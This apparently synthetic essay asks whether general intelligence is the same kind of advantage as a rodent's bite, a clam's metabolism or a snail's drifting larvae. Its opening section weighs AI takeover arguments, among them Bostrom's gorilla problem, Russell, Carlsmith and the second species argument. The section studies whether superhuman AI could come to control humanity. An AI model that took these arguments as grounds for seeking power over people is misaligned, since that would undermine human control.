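# Do biological fitness advantages resemble the advantage of general intelligence?

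## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

A biological fitness advantage is an inherited trait, such as a stronger jaw or seeds that travel farther, that helps an organism leave more descendants than its rivals in the same environment. General intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments by modelling, planning and learning. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) attribute human dominance of the planet to it. They infer that machines with more general intelligence than humans could come to dominate humans in a similar way.

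Some versions of this reasoning treat AI as the latest in a long series of encounters in the history of life, in which a better-equipped group of organisms met an established one. For example, rodents met older kinds of mammal, and clams met lampshells, sea animals that look like clams but belong to a different branch of the animal kingdom. How much these cases can teach us about AI depends on whether intelligence is the same kind of advantage as a jaw or a metabolism.

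### The gorilla problem

Bostrom (2014) argued in *Superintelligence* that humans owe their dominant position to what their brains can do: "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and he wrote that the fate of humans would likewise come to depend on machines if machines surpassed them in general intelligence. He added that humans have one advantage because they get to make the first move.

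In his sentence about claws, Bostrom treats muscles, claws and brains as things an animal may have more or less of, but he attributes dominance only to brains. He had explained why in an earlier essay, also titled *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), where he wrote that human brains are responsible for complex social organisation and for the stock of technical, economic and scientific advances. Oxford University Press's description of the later book gives the examples of knives, which are sharper than any animal's teeth, and bulldozers, which are stronger than any animal's muscles. On this view, a clever species can do without good teeth because it can make something better, which is most of the case for treating intelligence as a different kind of advantage.

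In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) called this worry the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. The name refers to the ancestors of the modern gorilla, which accidentally started the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago. Gorillas now have, in his words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Russell (2022) gives a shorter version of the argument in *If We Succeed*. Intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species, and humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so they will have to retain power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever the objectives and actions of others.

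This reasoning is also called the second species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and colleagues, lays it out in numbered premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential). The first premise is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. The second is that humans would therefore lose control of the future if another "species" with superior abilities appeared, and the third is that AI will be that species. The argument relies heavily on biology, both to explain human dominance and to support the "therefore" in the second premise, which generalizes from one case.

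### Devonian plants

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers objected that people who discuss extinction by AI often assume that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. They grant that humans have done so, but know of no nonhuman example. They write that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones many times. Their example is from the Late Devonian, more than 360 million years ago, when land plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. On the account they cite, those changes helped cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants.

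Geologists have found some support for a link between the plants and the extinctions, through nutrients washed into the water. The Geological Society of America's *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* describes a study of ancient lake deposits in Greenland, northern Scotland and Orkney. The researchers found raised levels of phosphorus, a plant nutrient, in five places. Each time they also found signs of early trees, including fossil spores and sometimes fossil stems of *Archaeopteris*, the earliest deeply rooting tree. According to Scientific American, deep roots drew phosphorus out of the bedrock and then decayed into mineral-rich soil. Phosphorus that washes out of soil feeds algae, and rotting algae use up the oxygen that sea animals need. In two of the five cases, the evidence coincided with a marine extinction event. Because the match is partial and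 only in timing, the trees are a plausible but unproven contributor to the extinctions.

Even if trees caused the marine extinctions, they did not outcompete anything by skill. Trees and fish did not compete for food or space, and trees gained nothing from the deaths of fish. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they list the ways one species can drive another extinct: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming, or altering the climate or the other's surroundings. The plants belong in the last category. Their example refutes the view that a superior mind protects a lineage from inferior ones. But Bostrom and Russell claimed that a superior mind can give its owner power over others, and a poisoned sea has little bearing on that.

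The example is also awkward for a reassuring essay, because if brainless plants could remove most species as a side effect of growing roots, the lack of rivalry between AI and people is little reason to feel safe. Richards and colleagues answer that people supply AI with its electricity, chips and buildings and can intervene at each step of any expansion. But that argument is about human control over AI, and its strength doesn't depend on what happened in the Devonian.

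Their aside about nonhuman examples weakens the rule that greater intelligence brings power over other species more than the example of plants does. If they are right, the evidence for that rule comes from a single species.

### Chimpanzees and mice

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) raises a similar doubt in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He thinks building agents much more intelligent than humans is dangerous, yet he calls the argument from human dominance "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants and moths.

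This could mean that something other than intelligence, such as accumulated culture and technology, explains human dominance. It could also mean that intelligence gives a species power over others only above some level, which chimpanzees have not reached. The two readings have very different consequences for AI, but comparing chimpanzees with mice can't show which is right. Chimpanzees have little to gain from there being fewer mice, so we shouldn't expect them to have used whatever advantage they have. A fair test would need two species that differ in intelligence but want the same things.

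Carlsmith gives more weight to another disanalogy. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. He adds that whether this control will be adequate is a substantial further question. The disanalogy would hold even if intelligence were an ordinary advantage. It also applies to the rodent and clam comparisons as much as to the gorilla one, since lampshells, for example, did not design clams.

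### Terms

*Fitness* is the expected reproductive success of an organism or genotype (a particular set of genes) in a given environment, relative to others there. On a lawn, a dandelion that flowers below the height of the mower blades leaves more seed than a tall one. The same plant would be less fit in an uncut meadow, where the grass would shade it. Because fitness is expected success, it doesn't depend on luck. If a child happens to pick the short dandelion before it seeds, the plant leaves no offspring, but its fitness is unchanged.

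A *clade* is an ancestor and all its descendants, such as the rodents. A *taxon* is any named group of organisms, and a *taxon-level advantage* is a trait that the group's members share and that biologists offer as the explanation for its success against a rival group. For example, all rodents have front teeth that never stop growing, so gnawing does not wear them away. These teeth are a candidate explanation for why rodents did well.

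*Displacement* is the decline of an established group caused by a rival, not a decline that the rival merely profits from. If a supermarket opens and the grocer across the road loses her customers to it and closes, the supermarket has displaced her. If she retires and the supermarket then buys her shop, it hasn't displaced her, although the street would look the same ten years later in both cases. A *niche* is the set of conditions and resources that allows a population to maintain itself. Bathroom mould needs damp, so an extractor fan that keeps the tiles dry puts the room outside its niche.

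The definition of *general intelligence* at the start of this section is close to Bostrom's, which combines common sense with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. A person shows general intelligence when she moves to a foreign city and within a year can find her way around, follow the local jokes and hold down a new job. A pocket calculator is better than her at arithmetic but can't do any of these other things.

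Russell and Carlsmith define intelligence differently, and the difference affects the argument. Russell measures a machine's intelligence by how far its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. On that definition, "more intelligent" already means something like "more likely to get its way", so it takes little further argument to connect intelligence to power. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and expressly excludes any broader notion of achieving objectives. Whether these abilities bring power is then an empirical question, and chimpanzees and mice are the right sort of evidence.

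An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on a goal. Carlsmith's example is a traveller who wants to get to New York, so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. Russell uses the word more broadly for anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats. The narrower sense is more useful here because a thermostat does not compare possible actions.

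A *reference class* is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class. For example, a homeowner who wonders whether her new kitchen will be finished late can ask ten neighbours about theirs. Those ten kitchens are her reference class, and if seven were late, the base rate of lateness is 70%. If her kitchen requires removing a load-bearing wall and none of theirs did, she has to decide how much to rely on that rate.

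### What depends on the answer

A forecaster who asks what AI may do to people is in the same position as the homeowner. If general intelligence is one advantage among many, the arrival of highly capable AI belongs in the same class as the arrival of the rodents and the clams. Each established group that survived a better-equipped newcomer is then some evidence that humans would survive AI, and each group that a newcomer displaced is evidence against it. Counting both would give the forecaster a starting base rate.

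If general intelligence differs in kind from biological fitness advantages, a long list of surviving clades is weak evidence about AI, however carefully biologists have compiled it. Forecasters would then have to estimate the risk from AI in some other way. Losing this reason for comfort would make them less certain, but it would not by itself be a reason to raise their estimate.

Humans and gorillas are also a biological case, so anyone who excludes the rodents and the clams has to explain why this case should be kept. They can fairly reply that the advantage was general intelligence in the human case, and perhaps only there. But that leaves a reference class with one member, which is too few to give much of a base rate. Keeping the whole class raises a different difficulty, because humans are its most extreme member.

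The outcomes being compared also differ somewhat. Fossils can show that a group dwindled or disappeared, whereas the gorilla problem is about which species is in control, and gorillas are still alive. A clade could survive for millions of years in habitat that another group had left to it, and a biologist counting survivors would call it a success. So even if intelligence gives exactly the same kind of advantage as good teeth, the fossil record of survival is much better evidence about whether humans would go extinct than about whether they would stay in control.

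People who think intelligence differs in kind from biological fitness advantages usually cite speed, dependence on a niche, or direction toward a goal. The argument about speed is that an agent that learns can change its behavior within its lifetime, while natural selection takes many generations to reshape a jaw. The argument about niches is that planning and learning carry over from one environment to the next, while a shell-cracking jaw is useful only where there are shells to crack. The argument about goals is that an agent picks its actions for their effects and can look for another way when a rival blocks the first, while a fast metabolism spreads without anybody intending it. Critics of this last argument answer that intelligence brings no drive to dominate.

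## Did better jaws, faster metabolism or wider dispersal win?

Biologists have suggested that an efficient bite helped rodents succeed, a fast metabolism helped clams, and larvae that drifted a long way helped certain sea snails. Researchers have estimated all three traits in extinct animals, but they have found it much harder to show that a trait decided which group prospered.

### Jaws

The older mammals that rodents met, the multituberculates, looked much like rodents but belonged to a separate branch of the mammals. They lasted for more than 130 million years, from the Middle Jurassic to the late Eocene, about 35 million years ago. They survived the mass extinction that killed the large dinosaurs, and their diversity peaked soon afterwards, in the early Paleocene. It then fell as rodents multiplied, until the group died out.

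The most common explanation is that rodents outcompeted them. The evidence is that they declined while rodents increased, and that the two groups seem to have had similar diets, body sizes and habitats. Neither observation identifies anything rodents did better.

In *Functional tests of the competitive exclusion hypothesis for multituberculate extinction*, Adams, Rayfield and colleagues (2019) looked for a competitive advantage in rodents' skulls. They reasoned that multituberculates would have lost out if rodents could gather and chew the same food more efficiently, so they predicted that rodent skulls would bear less stress during a bite, produce a stronger bite, and better resist bending and twisting.

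To test this, they compared the multituberculate *Kryptobaatar*, an 85-gram animal from the Late Cretaceous of Mongolia, with four living rodents: a house mouse, a brown rat, a grey squirrel and a guinea pig. They used the finite-element method, which engineers use to predict how a bridge or a machine part will behave under load. They built a digital model of each skull and lower jaw from CT scans. Software divided each model into a mesh of small blocks, called elements, because a computer can calculate how a simple block deforms much more easily than how a whole skull does.

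The team gave the elements the stiffness of rodent bone and teeth. They fixed each model at the jaw joint and the biting tooth, and applied forces where the chewing muscles attach, in the direction each muscle pulls. The computer then calculated the stress in every element, which is roughly the force per unit area inside the bone. The researchers summarised each skull by the median stress across its elements, because the points where they had fixed the model produce falsely high values that would have made an average misleading.

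The same models gave the bite force, which is the force at the fixed tooth. Adams and colleagues used it to calculate two measures, mechanical efficiency and the bite force quotient. Mechanical efficiency is the bite force divided by the total force of the chewing muscles. If the muscles pull with 100 newtons and the tooth presses with 30, the efficiency is 0.3. The bite force quotient adjusts the bite force for body mass, since a guinea pig should bite harder than a mouse simply because it is bigger.

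| Animal | Body mass (grams) | Incisor bite (newtons) | Bite force quotient, incisors | Bite force quotient, rearmost molars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kryptobaatar* | 85 | 2.51 | 21 | 73 |
| House mouse | 21 | 5.05 | 101 | 335 |
| Brown rat | 300 | 11.84 | 47 | 177 |
| Grey squirrel | 533 | 15.19 | 43 | 134 |
| Guinea pig | 728 | 10.08 | 24 | 88 |

All four rodents did better than *Kryptobaatar* on both measures. The mouse bit twice as hard with its incisors, although it weighed only a quarter as much. Mechanical efficiency was 23 to 28% higher in the rodents' lower jaws and 14 to 42% higher in their crania (the skull without the lower jaw). Multituberculates also had an enlarged premolar that they probably used to break into tough food, but *Kryptobaatar*'s quotient at that tooth was 33, which is higher than the guinea pig's at the incisors but lower than the other three rodents'.

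The other two predictions failed. The mouse and the rat had the highest stresses, and only the guinea pig had consistently lower stress than *Kryptobaatar*. The researchers estimated resistance to bending and twisting by treating the jaw and snout as beams fixed at one end and calculating their strength from how bone is distributed in cross-section. They scaled all the models to the same length so that only shape would matter. The lower jaws hardly differed. The squirrel's snout was stronger than *Kryptobaatar*'s, and the guinea pig's was stronger on some measures, but the mouse's and rat's were weaker.

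Whether rodents had the better skull depends on the measure. Adams and colleagues argue that bite force mattered more. Bone gives way at a stress of about 130 megapascals when stretched and 180 when compressed, and all five animals stayed well below those limits. An animal gains little from a skull much stronger than its meals require. The rodents also had more muscle relative to bone, which raises both bite force and stress.

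This is a sensible argument, but the researchers made it after seeing the results. They first treated low stress as a sign of superiority, then concluded that stress was unlikely to matter much when the rodents turned out to have higher stress. A researcher who can choose the measure afterwards will often find one on which the surviving group was better. The bite-force result is more convincing because they had predicted it, although it was one success among three predictions.

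The case for bite force also depends on the available food. As forests dried in the late Paleocene and early Eocene, when multituberculates were declining fastest, soft seeds and fruits became scarce and hard, dry seeds became more common. A stronger bite would have helped rodents open the hard seeds and husk soft ones faster, since animals usually need several bites to get through a shell. It would have been less of an advantage in a wetter forest full of soft fruit.

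Because jaws work as levers, a jaw arranged to bite with less force can close faster, which is useful for catching insects. *Kryptobaatar* was small and probably ate more animals than plants, so its weak bite may have suited it well, a possibility that Adams and colleagues raise. The gap in bite force could therefore reflect a difference in diet rather than an inferior design.

The comparison also uses animals from the wrong periods. *Kryptobaatar* lived 10 to 35 million years before the multituberculates that shared their habitats with rodents, and the four rodents come after nearly 60 million years of rodent evolution. The researchers used these animals because they had good scans of them. Part of the main chewing muscle attaches to the snout in living rodents, but it did not in the earliest ones. Other studies estimate the benefit of this arrangement at around 5% for incisor bites in squirrel-like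 rodents and 10 to 20% for molar bites in rodents built like guinea pigs. Subtracting that benefit from the rodents' results would still leave *Kryptobaatar* behind in most comparisons, but it would remove much of the gap in some.

*Kryptobaatar* may not have been much of a rival to rodents anyway. Plant eaters tend to have teeth with more complex surfaces, and *Kryptobaatar* scored 132 on the measure of complexity that Adams and colleagues cite, against 167 for the mouse, 230 for the guinea pig and 239 for the rat. Most evidence suggests that early rodents ate plants or seeds. Their most likely competitors among the multituberculates were later plant eaters, whose jaws may have been more efficient, but nobody has yet run the same test on their skulls.

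The muscles and teeth add further uncertainty. The team had to reconstruct the muscles from marks on the bones, and a sharp cusp breaks food more easily than a blunt one at the same force. However, *Kryptobaatar* has some features of a burrowing animal, and burrowers tend to bite hard, so other multituberculates may have had even weaker bites.

Adams and colleagues call their support for competition "tentative", which seems right. They identified a plausible advantage, but did not measure it in the rodents and multituberculates that met or show that it caused the decline. If rodents did displace multituberculates, jaws may have been only part of the reason. Rodents' young were probably larger at birth after a longer pregnancy, and multituberculates apparently couldn't run for long, at a time when new predators were spreading.

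### Metabolism

Bivalves (such as clams, mussels and oysters) and brachiopods (lampshells) both filter food from seawater, and for a long time biologists regarded them as competitors. Brachiopods were more diverse until about 252 million years ago, when the Permian-Triassic mass extinction, the most severe on record, killed most of them. Bivalves have been more diverse ever since.

A clam has much more flesh than a brachiopod with a shell of the same size, and it uses more energy. In *Metabolic dominance of bivalves predates brachiopod diversity decline*, Payne, Heim and colleagues (2014) compared the two groups' energy use over their history instead of counting their species. Nobody can measure a fossil's metabolism, so they estimated it from body size data on 6,066 genera (groups of closely related species).

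They found that bivalves already used more energy than brachiopods in the Palaeozoic, when brachiopods were more numerous and diverse. The bivalves' lead began more than 150 million years before brachiopod diversity collapsed. Since then, bivalves' energy use has grown more than a hundredfold, while that of brachiopods has fallen by more than half.

Given these figures, bivalves are unlikely to have grown mainly by taking energy from brachiopods. Suppose bivalves started with 100 units of energy a year and ended with 10,000. Brachiopods used less than bivalves throughout, so they started with fewer than 100 units. Even if bivalves had taken all of that energy, it would explain at most about 1% of the 9,900 units they gained. *Metabolic rise of bivalves independent of brachiopod diversity decline*, an earlier conference abstract by the same team based on 3,981 genera, also concluded that nearly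 all the growth came from new resources. The conversion from body size to energy is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion.

Payne and colleagues show that bivalves didn't need to displace brachiopods to expand, but their calculation doesn't settle whether bivalves harmed brachiopods. Bivalves could have taken resources that were a tiny share of what they used but most of what brachiopods depended on. To test for harm, researchers have to look at what happened to brachiopods when bivalves became more common.

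*Comparative physiology of suspension feeding in living articulate brachiopods and bivalves* reports that living brachiopods collect significantly less food from the water than mussels of similar body mass. The researchers took this as support for the idea that competition and other interactions between species partly explain why bivalves replaced brachiopods. However, their brachiopods came from deep, dark fjords or soft seabeds, and their mussels came from shallower, better-lit water in the same areas, so the difference may partly reflect where the animals lived.

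Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) directly tested the competition hypothesis in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*. Earlier researchers had mostly compared the number of genera alive at different times. That number can fall because the rate at which existing genera disappear (extinction) rises or because the rate at which new ones appear (origination) falls. These would point to different causes, so Guo and colleagues estimated the two rates separately.

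Their data were fossil occurrences, each a record of a genus at one place and time. After cleaning, they had 179,030 occurrences for bivalves and 153,011 for brachiopods, dating from the Cambrian period onward. They revised the records from the Permian to the Jurassic by hand because bivalves overtook brachiopods during that time. The first and last fossils of a genus rarely mark its true beginning and end, since most animals leave no fossils. A program called PyRate estimates how likely fossils were to form and be found. It uses this to estimate when each genus began and ended, and the rates of origination and extinction. Like other Bayesian methods, it gives a range of plausible values for each rate.

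The second step was a multivariate birth-death model, in which the rates change with outside factors. In its exponential form, the origination rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = λ₀ × exp(*G*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *G*₂*x*₂(*t*) + …)

where λ₀ is a baseline rate, each *x* is a factor such as temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, and each *G* is the strength of that factor's effect. If *G* is −1 for temperature, then going from the coldest to the hottest time in the data would cut the origination rate to about 37% of what it had been. Extinction has a similar equation. The researchers included ten factors: the diversity of brachiopods, of bivalves and of their predators, and seven features of the environment, including sea level and the chemistry of the oceans.

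If bivalves and brachiopods had competed, a rise in bivalve diversity should have reduced brachiopod origination, increased brachiopod extinction, or both. Over the whole period from the Permian to the Jurassic, brachiopod origination was lower when bivalve diversity was higher, which at first sight fits competition.

But bivalve origination was also lower when bivalve diversity was higher. Guo and colleagues attribute both patterns to mass extinctions, which left few genera alive and were followed by bursts of new ones in many groups of sea animals. When they analysed intervals without a mass extinction, they found no sign that bivalves suppressed brachiopods. They also separated bivalves that lived on the seabed, as most brachiopods did, from those that burrowed into it. The bivalves on the seabed should have been the stronger competitors, but it was the diversity of the burrowers that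 was negatively linked to origination in all the groups.

The recovery of the surviving brachiopods is also hard to reconcile with competition. The Permian-Triassic extinction wiped out five brachiopod orders (large groups of related genera), while the main groups of bivalves survived. The brachiopod extinction rate was almost double that of bivalves. But the surviving brachiopod orders diversified again among abundant bivalves, and by the Middle to Late Jurassic they had as many genera as in the Permian.

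Temperature was the one environmental factor that clearly seemed to favour bivalves. The sea became extremely hot after the mass extinction. Bivalves began to recover at once, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and recovered mainly as the water cooled. In the model, high temperatures around this time went with much lower brachiopod origination but had no significant effect on bivalve origination. Later warming, in the Early Jurassic, gives some independent support. *Ocean warming affected faunal dynamics of benthic invertebrate assemblages*, a study of fossils in Spain, found that the earlier brachiopods died out and different ones eventually replaced them, while many bivalves were present both before and after.

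If this is right, bivalves' physiology helped them cope better than brachiopods with conditions that were killing both groups, rather than helping them outcompete brachiopods, as the competition hypothesis supposed. By the definition given earlier, this is not displacement, because the brachiopods would have suffered in the heat even without bivalves.

Liow and colleagues (2015), however, used a different statistical method, based on equations for quantities that change partly at random. They found that brachiopod origination rose after bivalve extinction and took this as evidence that the two groups had interacted. Guo and colleagues reply that, in the same analysis, brachiopod origination also rose after brachiopod extinction. A mass extinction that struck both groups would therefore produce the same pattern without any competition.

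Reitan and Liow tried to solve this problem in 2017 by analysing several relationships together, and again found the link from bivalve extinction to brachiopod origination. Guo and colleagues object that the same model had bivalve extinction causing brachiopod extinction, which makes little sense if the two groups were rivals. Reitan and Liow had read such links as a sign that the groups simply had similar rates. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves less reason to take the one link that suggests competition at face value.

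The newer analysis also has gaps. It leaves out seawater oxygen and acidity because there are no long continuous records of either, and it could not test whether brachiopods lost their preferred habitats. Its search for causes stops at the end of the Jurassic, but much of today's difference in diversity arose later, when bivalves diversified rapidly and brachiopods did not match them. Guo and colleagues do not claim to know why. They make a strong case that bivalves did not cause the brachiopod collapse, but a weaker case that bivalves never affected brachiopods.

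Competition can occur on a small scale. In cage experiments that Guo and colleagues cite, mussels increased the death rate of brachiopods, especially when predators were absent. Predators and other disturbances usually stop competition from excluding brachiopods, and in parts of the modern ocean brachiopods are much more abundant than bivalves.

A fast metabolism can also be a burden, because the animal needs more food to stay alive. Strotz, Saupe and colleagues (2018) estimated the resting metabolic rates of bivalves and snails that have lived in the western Atlantic over roughly the last five million years. *Body-size evolution in gastropods across the Plio-Pleistocene extinction in the western Atlantic* summarises their finding that species with higher rates were more likely to go extinct, most clearly when they lived in a small area. So even if an energetic life helped bivalves as a group,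 a faster metabolism did not generally protect mollusc species from extinction.

### Dispersal

Many sea snails begin life as planktotrophic larvae, which feed on plankton and may drift for weeks before they settle. Others hatch as small crawling adults, or as larvae that live on yolk and settle quickly. Drifting larvae can colonise distant coasts, and a storm or disease that kills the snails in one bay is less likely to destroy a species that also lives in many others.

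Larvae rarely become fossils, but most adult snails keep their larval shell at the tip of their spire. According to *The Central Paratethys Sea*, a study of an ancient European sea, a larval shell with more than three whorls and a small starting point suggests that the larva fed in the plankton, while one with fewer than two and a quarter whorls and a large starting point suggests that it lived on yolk. The boundary isn't sharp, so some species are hard to classify, but palaeontologists can often tell how a snail fed as a larva from a fossil tens of millions of years old.

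Jablonski (1986), in *Larval ecology and macroevolution in marine invertebrates*, used this method on snails from the Late Cretaceous. Species with planktotrophic larvae, which feed while drifting in the plankton, had wider geographic ranges and lower extinction rates. Their median duration was about six million years, compared with about two million for species without such larvae. They also gave rise to new species less often. These effects were stronger than those of various traits of the adult snails.

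The same drifting explains both the longer survival and the lower speciation. Larvae carry genes from one population to another, which keeps the populations similar. A new species usually forms only when a population stays separate long enough to become different from the others. Snails whose young stay near home form many small, isolated populations, so they produce new species more often, but those species die out more easily. Around the Cape Verde islands, for example, two groups of living snails without planktotrophic larvae have each split into several local species.

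Drifting lowers both the speciation rate and the extinction rate, so it does not clearly make a group larger. A group grows only if its speciation rate is higher than its extinction rate. If a species faces a constant risk of extinction, a median duration of six million years corresponds to an extinction rate of about 12% per million years, and a median of two million years corresponds to about 35%. The group with drifting larvae would therefore grow if each species produced a new one more often than about once in nine million years, while the other group would need a new one more often than about once in three million years. But the group without drifting larvae also produces species faster, so it could end up either smaller or larger than the group with them.

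Dispersal can also promote speciation. If a few larvae reach a remote island and no others follow, their descendants may evolve into a new species. Better dispersal can therefore produce more or fewer species, depending on how often later arrivals reach the same place. Jablonski's snails suggest that mixing between populations mattered more than this isolation, at least in the seas he studied.

The link between larvae and range may be less direct too. *Biotic influences on species duration*, a study of traits in marine molluscs, found no direct association between larval type and range. Planktotrophic snails had wide ranges only as part of a three-way relationship that also included how long the species lasted. One possible reason is that species that last longer have more time to spread. Some of the range that biologists attribute to drifting larvae could then be a result of long survival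 as well as a cause of it.

Drifting larvae gave protection only in ordinary times. Jablonski found that larval type did not affect which genera survived the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Widespread genera survived better, regardless of how widely their individual species were spread. A genus with many species that had small ranges scattered around the world could do better than one with a few wide-ranging species on a single coast. He concluded that mass extinctions differ from ordinary extinction in more than intensity, and that they may be "indifferent to the quality of adaptation".

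Drifting larvae also depend on currents and plankton. *The Central Paratethys Sea* describes a period roughly 15 million years ago when strong currents and widespread upwelling of deep water favoured snails with planktotrophic (plankton-feeding) larvae. These larvae do well where plankton is plentiful and a current can carry them to a suitable shore. In an isolated basin with little plankton, a snail that hatches ready to crawl may be better off.

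Of the three advantages, wider dispersal has the best evidence that it affected how long species lasted, but the least to do with one group displacing another. Nothing in Jablonski's results suggests that snails with drifting larvae drove out the others, and both kinds still live in the sea. The two kinds differ in how their species begin and end, and neither is an established group that a newcomer defeated.

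### What the three cases have in common

None of these animals could change the trait when it stopped being useful, although their lineages could evolve. A brachiopod in the hot Early Triassic sea could not acquire a clam's tolerance of heat, and a snail could not respond to a change in the current by keeping its young at home. Their behaviour was more flexible, since snails can switch between prey and rodents can learn where to find seeds, but the traits that researchers measured were fixed.

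The benefits also depended on conditions that the animals didn't control. Hard seeds made a strong bite useful, heat gave bivalves an opportunity, and drifting larvae protected snails until the end-Cretaceous extinction. A single score for how well equipped rodents or bivalves were would therefore not predict their success everywhere. The ability to plan differs from a strong jaw in this respect only if its benefits depend less on conditions.

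A forecaster who wants a base rate for what happens when a better-equipped group meets an established one should count these cases carefully. The multituberculates may have been displaced, and there is tentative evidence that jaws contributed. The brachiopods probably weren't displaced, at least when they collapsed, although they are a familiar example of displacement. The snails don't belong in the count. These cases therefore include fewer clear victories for better equipment than the usual stories suggest, but they don't show that established groups withstood superior rivals. The brachiopods that diversified again after the mass extinction are weak evidence of successful resistance if bivalves never put much pressure on them.

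## Does an advantage for individuals become an advantage for the whole group?

An advantage for individuals does not necessarily benefit the whole group, although the usual stories about rodents and clams rely on that inference. If a rodent that opens seeds faster leaves more young, it does not follow that rodents as a whole prosper. Similarly, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so natural selection favours tall trees. But once every tree has grown taller, the forest catches no more light than before, and each tree has used more of its energy to grow wood.

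Self-fertilisation in plants is a stronger case because it spreads among individuals but seems to disadvantage the species that evolve it. A plant that needs a partner passes on its genes through its own seeds and through pollen that lands on other plants. A plant that can also pollinate itself is both mother and father of some of its seeds. *Recent Loss of Self-Incompatibility by Degradation of the Male Component* puts the resulting advantage of a gene that promotes selfing at 3 to 2. Selfing plants can also set seed when pollinators are scarce. Their inbred offspring are often weaker, but selfing should spread wherever the gains outweigh this weakness.

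Many species in the nightshade family, which includes tomatoes and potatoes, cannot fertilise themselves because they reject their own pollen. *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010) reports that these species diversify significantly faster than nightshades that accept it. Suppose 4% of the self-rejecting species become self-fertile every million years and none ever change back. If both kinds otherwise increased at the same rate, nearly all nightshade species would eventually be self-fertile. But if, apart from these changes, the self-rejecting species increase by 10% per million years and the self-fertile ones by 2%, each kind eventually makes up half of the species.

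*Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification* (Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues, 2019) later fitted 29 models to data on the same family. Breeding system still helped explain which lineages diversified, but only together with another, unobserved factor. Rejecting one's own pollen is therefore probably only part of the reason for the faster diversification.

### Species selection

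In *species selection*, a trait becomes more common among species because it helps the species that have it last longer or give rise to more new species, which inherit it. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) distinguishes a broad sense of the term from a strict one. In the broad sense, which he prefers to call species sorting, the trait may belong to individual organisms, as diet and body size do. In the strict sense, it must belong to the species as a whole, as geographic range size does.

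In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) use squirrels to explain the difference between sorting and species selection. If grey squirrels forage better than red ones and the reds die out, competition between individual squirrels explains the whole outcome, so this is only sorting. If sexual species outlast asexual ones because their genetic variety helps them adapt to sudden changes in the environment, competition between individuals does not explain the outcome, so this would be species selection in the strict sense.

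An advantage for individuals can also benefit the group. Jablonski gives the example of a widespread species whose members eat many kinds of food. Both traits may protect the species. In the opposite extreme, called evolutionary suicide, individuals become fitter in a way that drives their own species extinct. This occurs in many ecological models, but few researchers have looked for it in real populations, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*.

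A biologist who writes that grey squirrels have an advantage could therefore mean that they outcompete red squirrels where the two meet, that their species will last longer, or that it will produce more daughter species. A group can have any one of these advantages without the others. The sea snail species with drifting larvae, for example, lasted longer but split less often.

### Dogs that specialised in meat

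The dog family arose in North America about 40 million years ago and produced more than 130 species there, in three subfamilies. Only one subfamily, which includes wolves and foxes, survives. All three produced large *hypercarnivores*, animals whose diet is more than 70% meat. An individual dog could gain a lot from this diet, because meat is rich in energy and easier to digest than plants. But large prey is scarce and dangerous, and other predators fight over the carcass.

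The dogs' teeth also changed, with longer slicing blades and smaller grinding surfaces. Lineages rarely regain parts of teeth that they have lost, so one that had specialised in meat was unlikely to return to a mixed diet.

In *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations*, Balisi, Casey and Van Valkenburgh (2018) investigated whether specialist species lasted as long as others. They measured tooth blades, grinding surfaces and jaw depth in 45 living species, including raccoons, foxes and hyenas. They combined these measurements into a score for how carnivorous an animal is, then scored 93 extinct dog species the same way. To estimate how long each species lasted, they used PyRate, the program that Guo's team later applied to clams and brachiopods.

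Short-lived species turned up at every point on the scale, but the longest-lived ones, including *Cormocyon copei* at about 13 million years, all had mixed diets. In the more carnivorous half of the dogs, durations fell as specialisation in meat increased. This trend was barely significant (p = 0.044), and Balisi and colleagues had left out the three species that count most against it, specialists that lasted between six and nine million years. A second method, which concentrates on the longest-lived species at each degree of specialisation, gave a clearer decline. It is less sensitive to species that seem short-lived only because few of their fossils survive. In the less carnivorous half, specialists also tended to have shorter durations, but that trend was not significant.

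Two years later, Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020), in *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, tested whether large meat specialists were more likely to go extinct. They classed 32 of 132 species as large hypercarnivores, mostly dogs of 20 kilograms or more. At 17 points in the family's history, they compared the species that died out with those that survived. The two groups differed significantly in size and diet only at the last point, about 11,000 years ago, when the dire wolf and two other large hypercarnivores disappeared from North America. Balisi and Van Valkenburgh suspect human influence. Before then, large hypercarnivores had gone extinct at about the same rate as other dogs.

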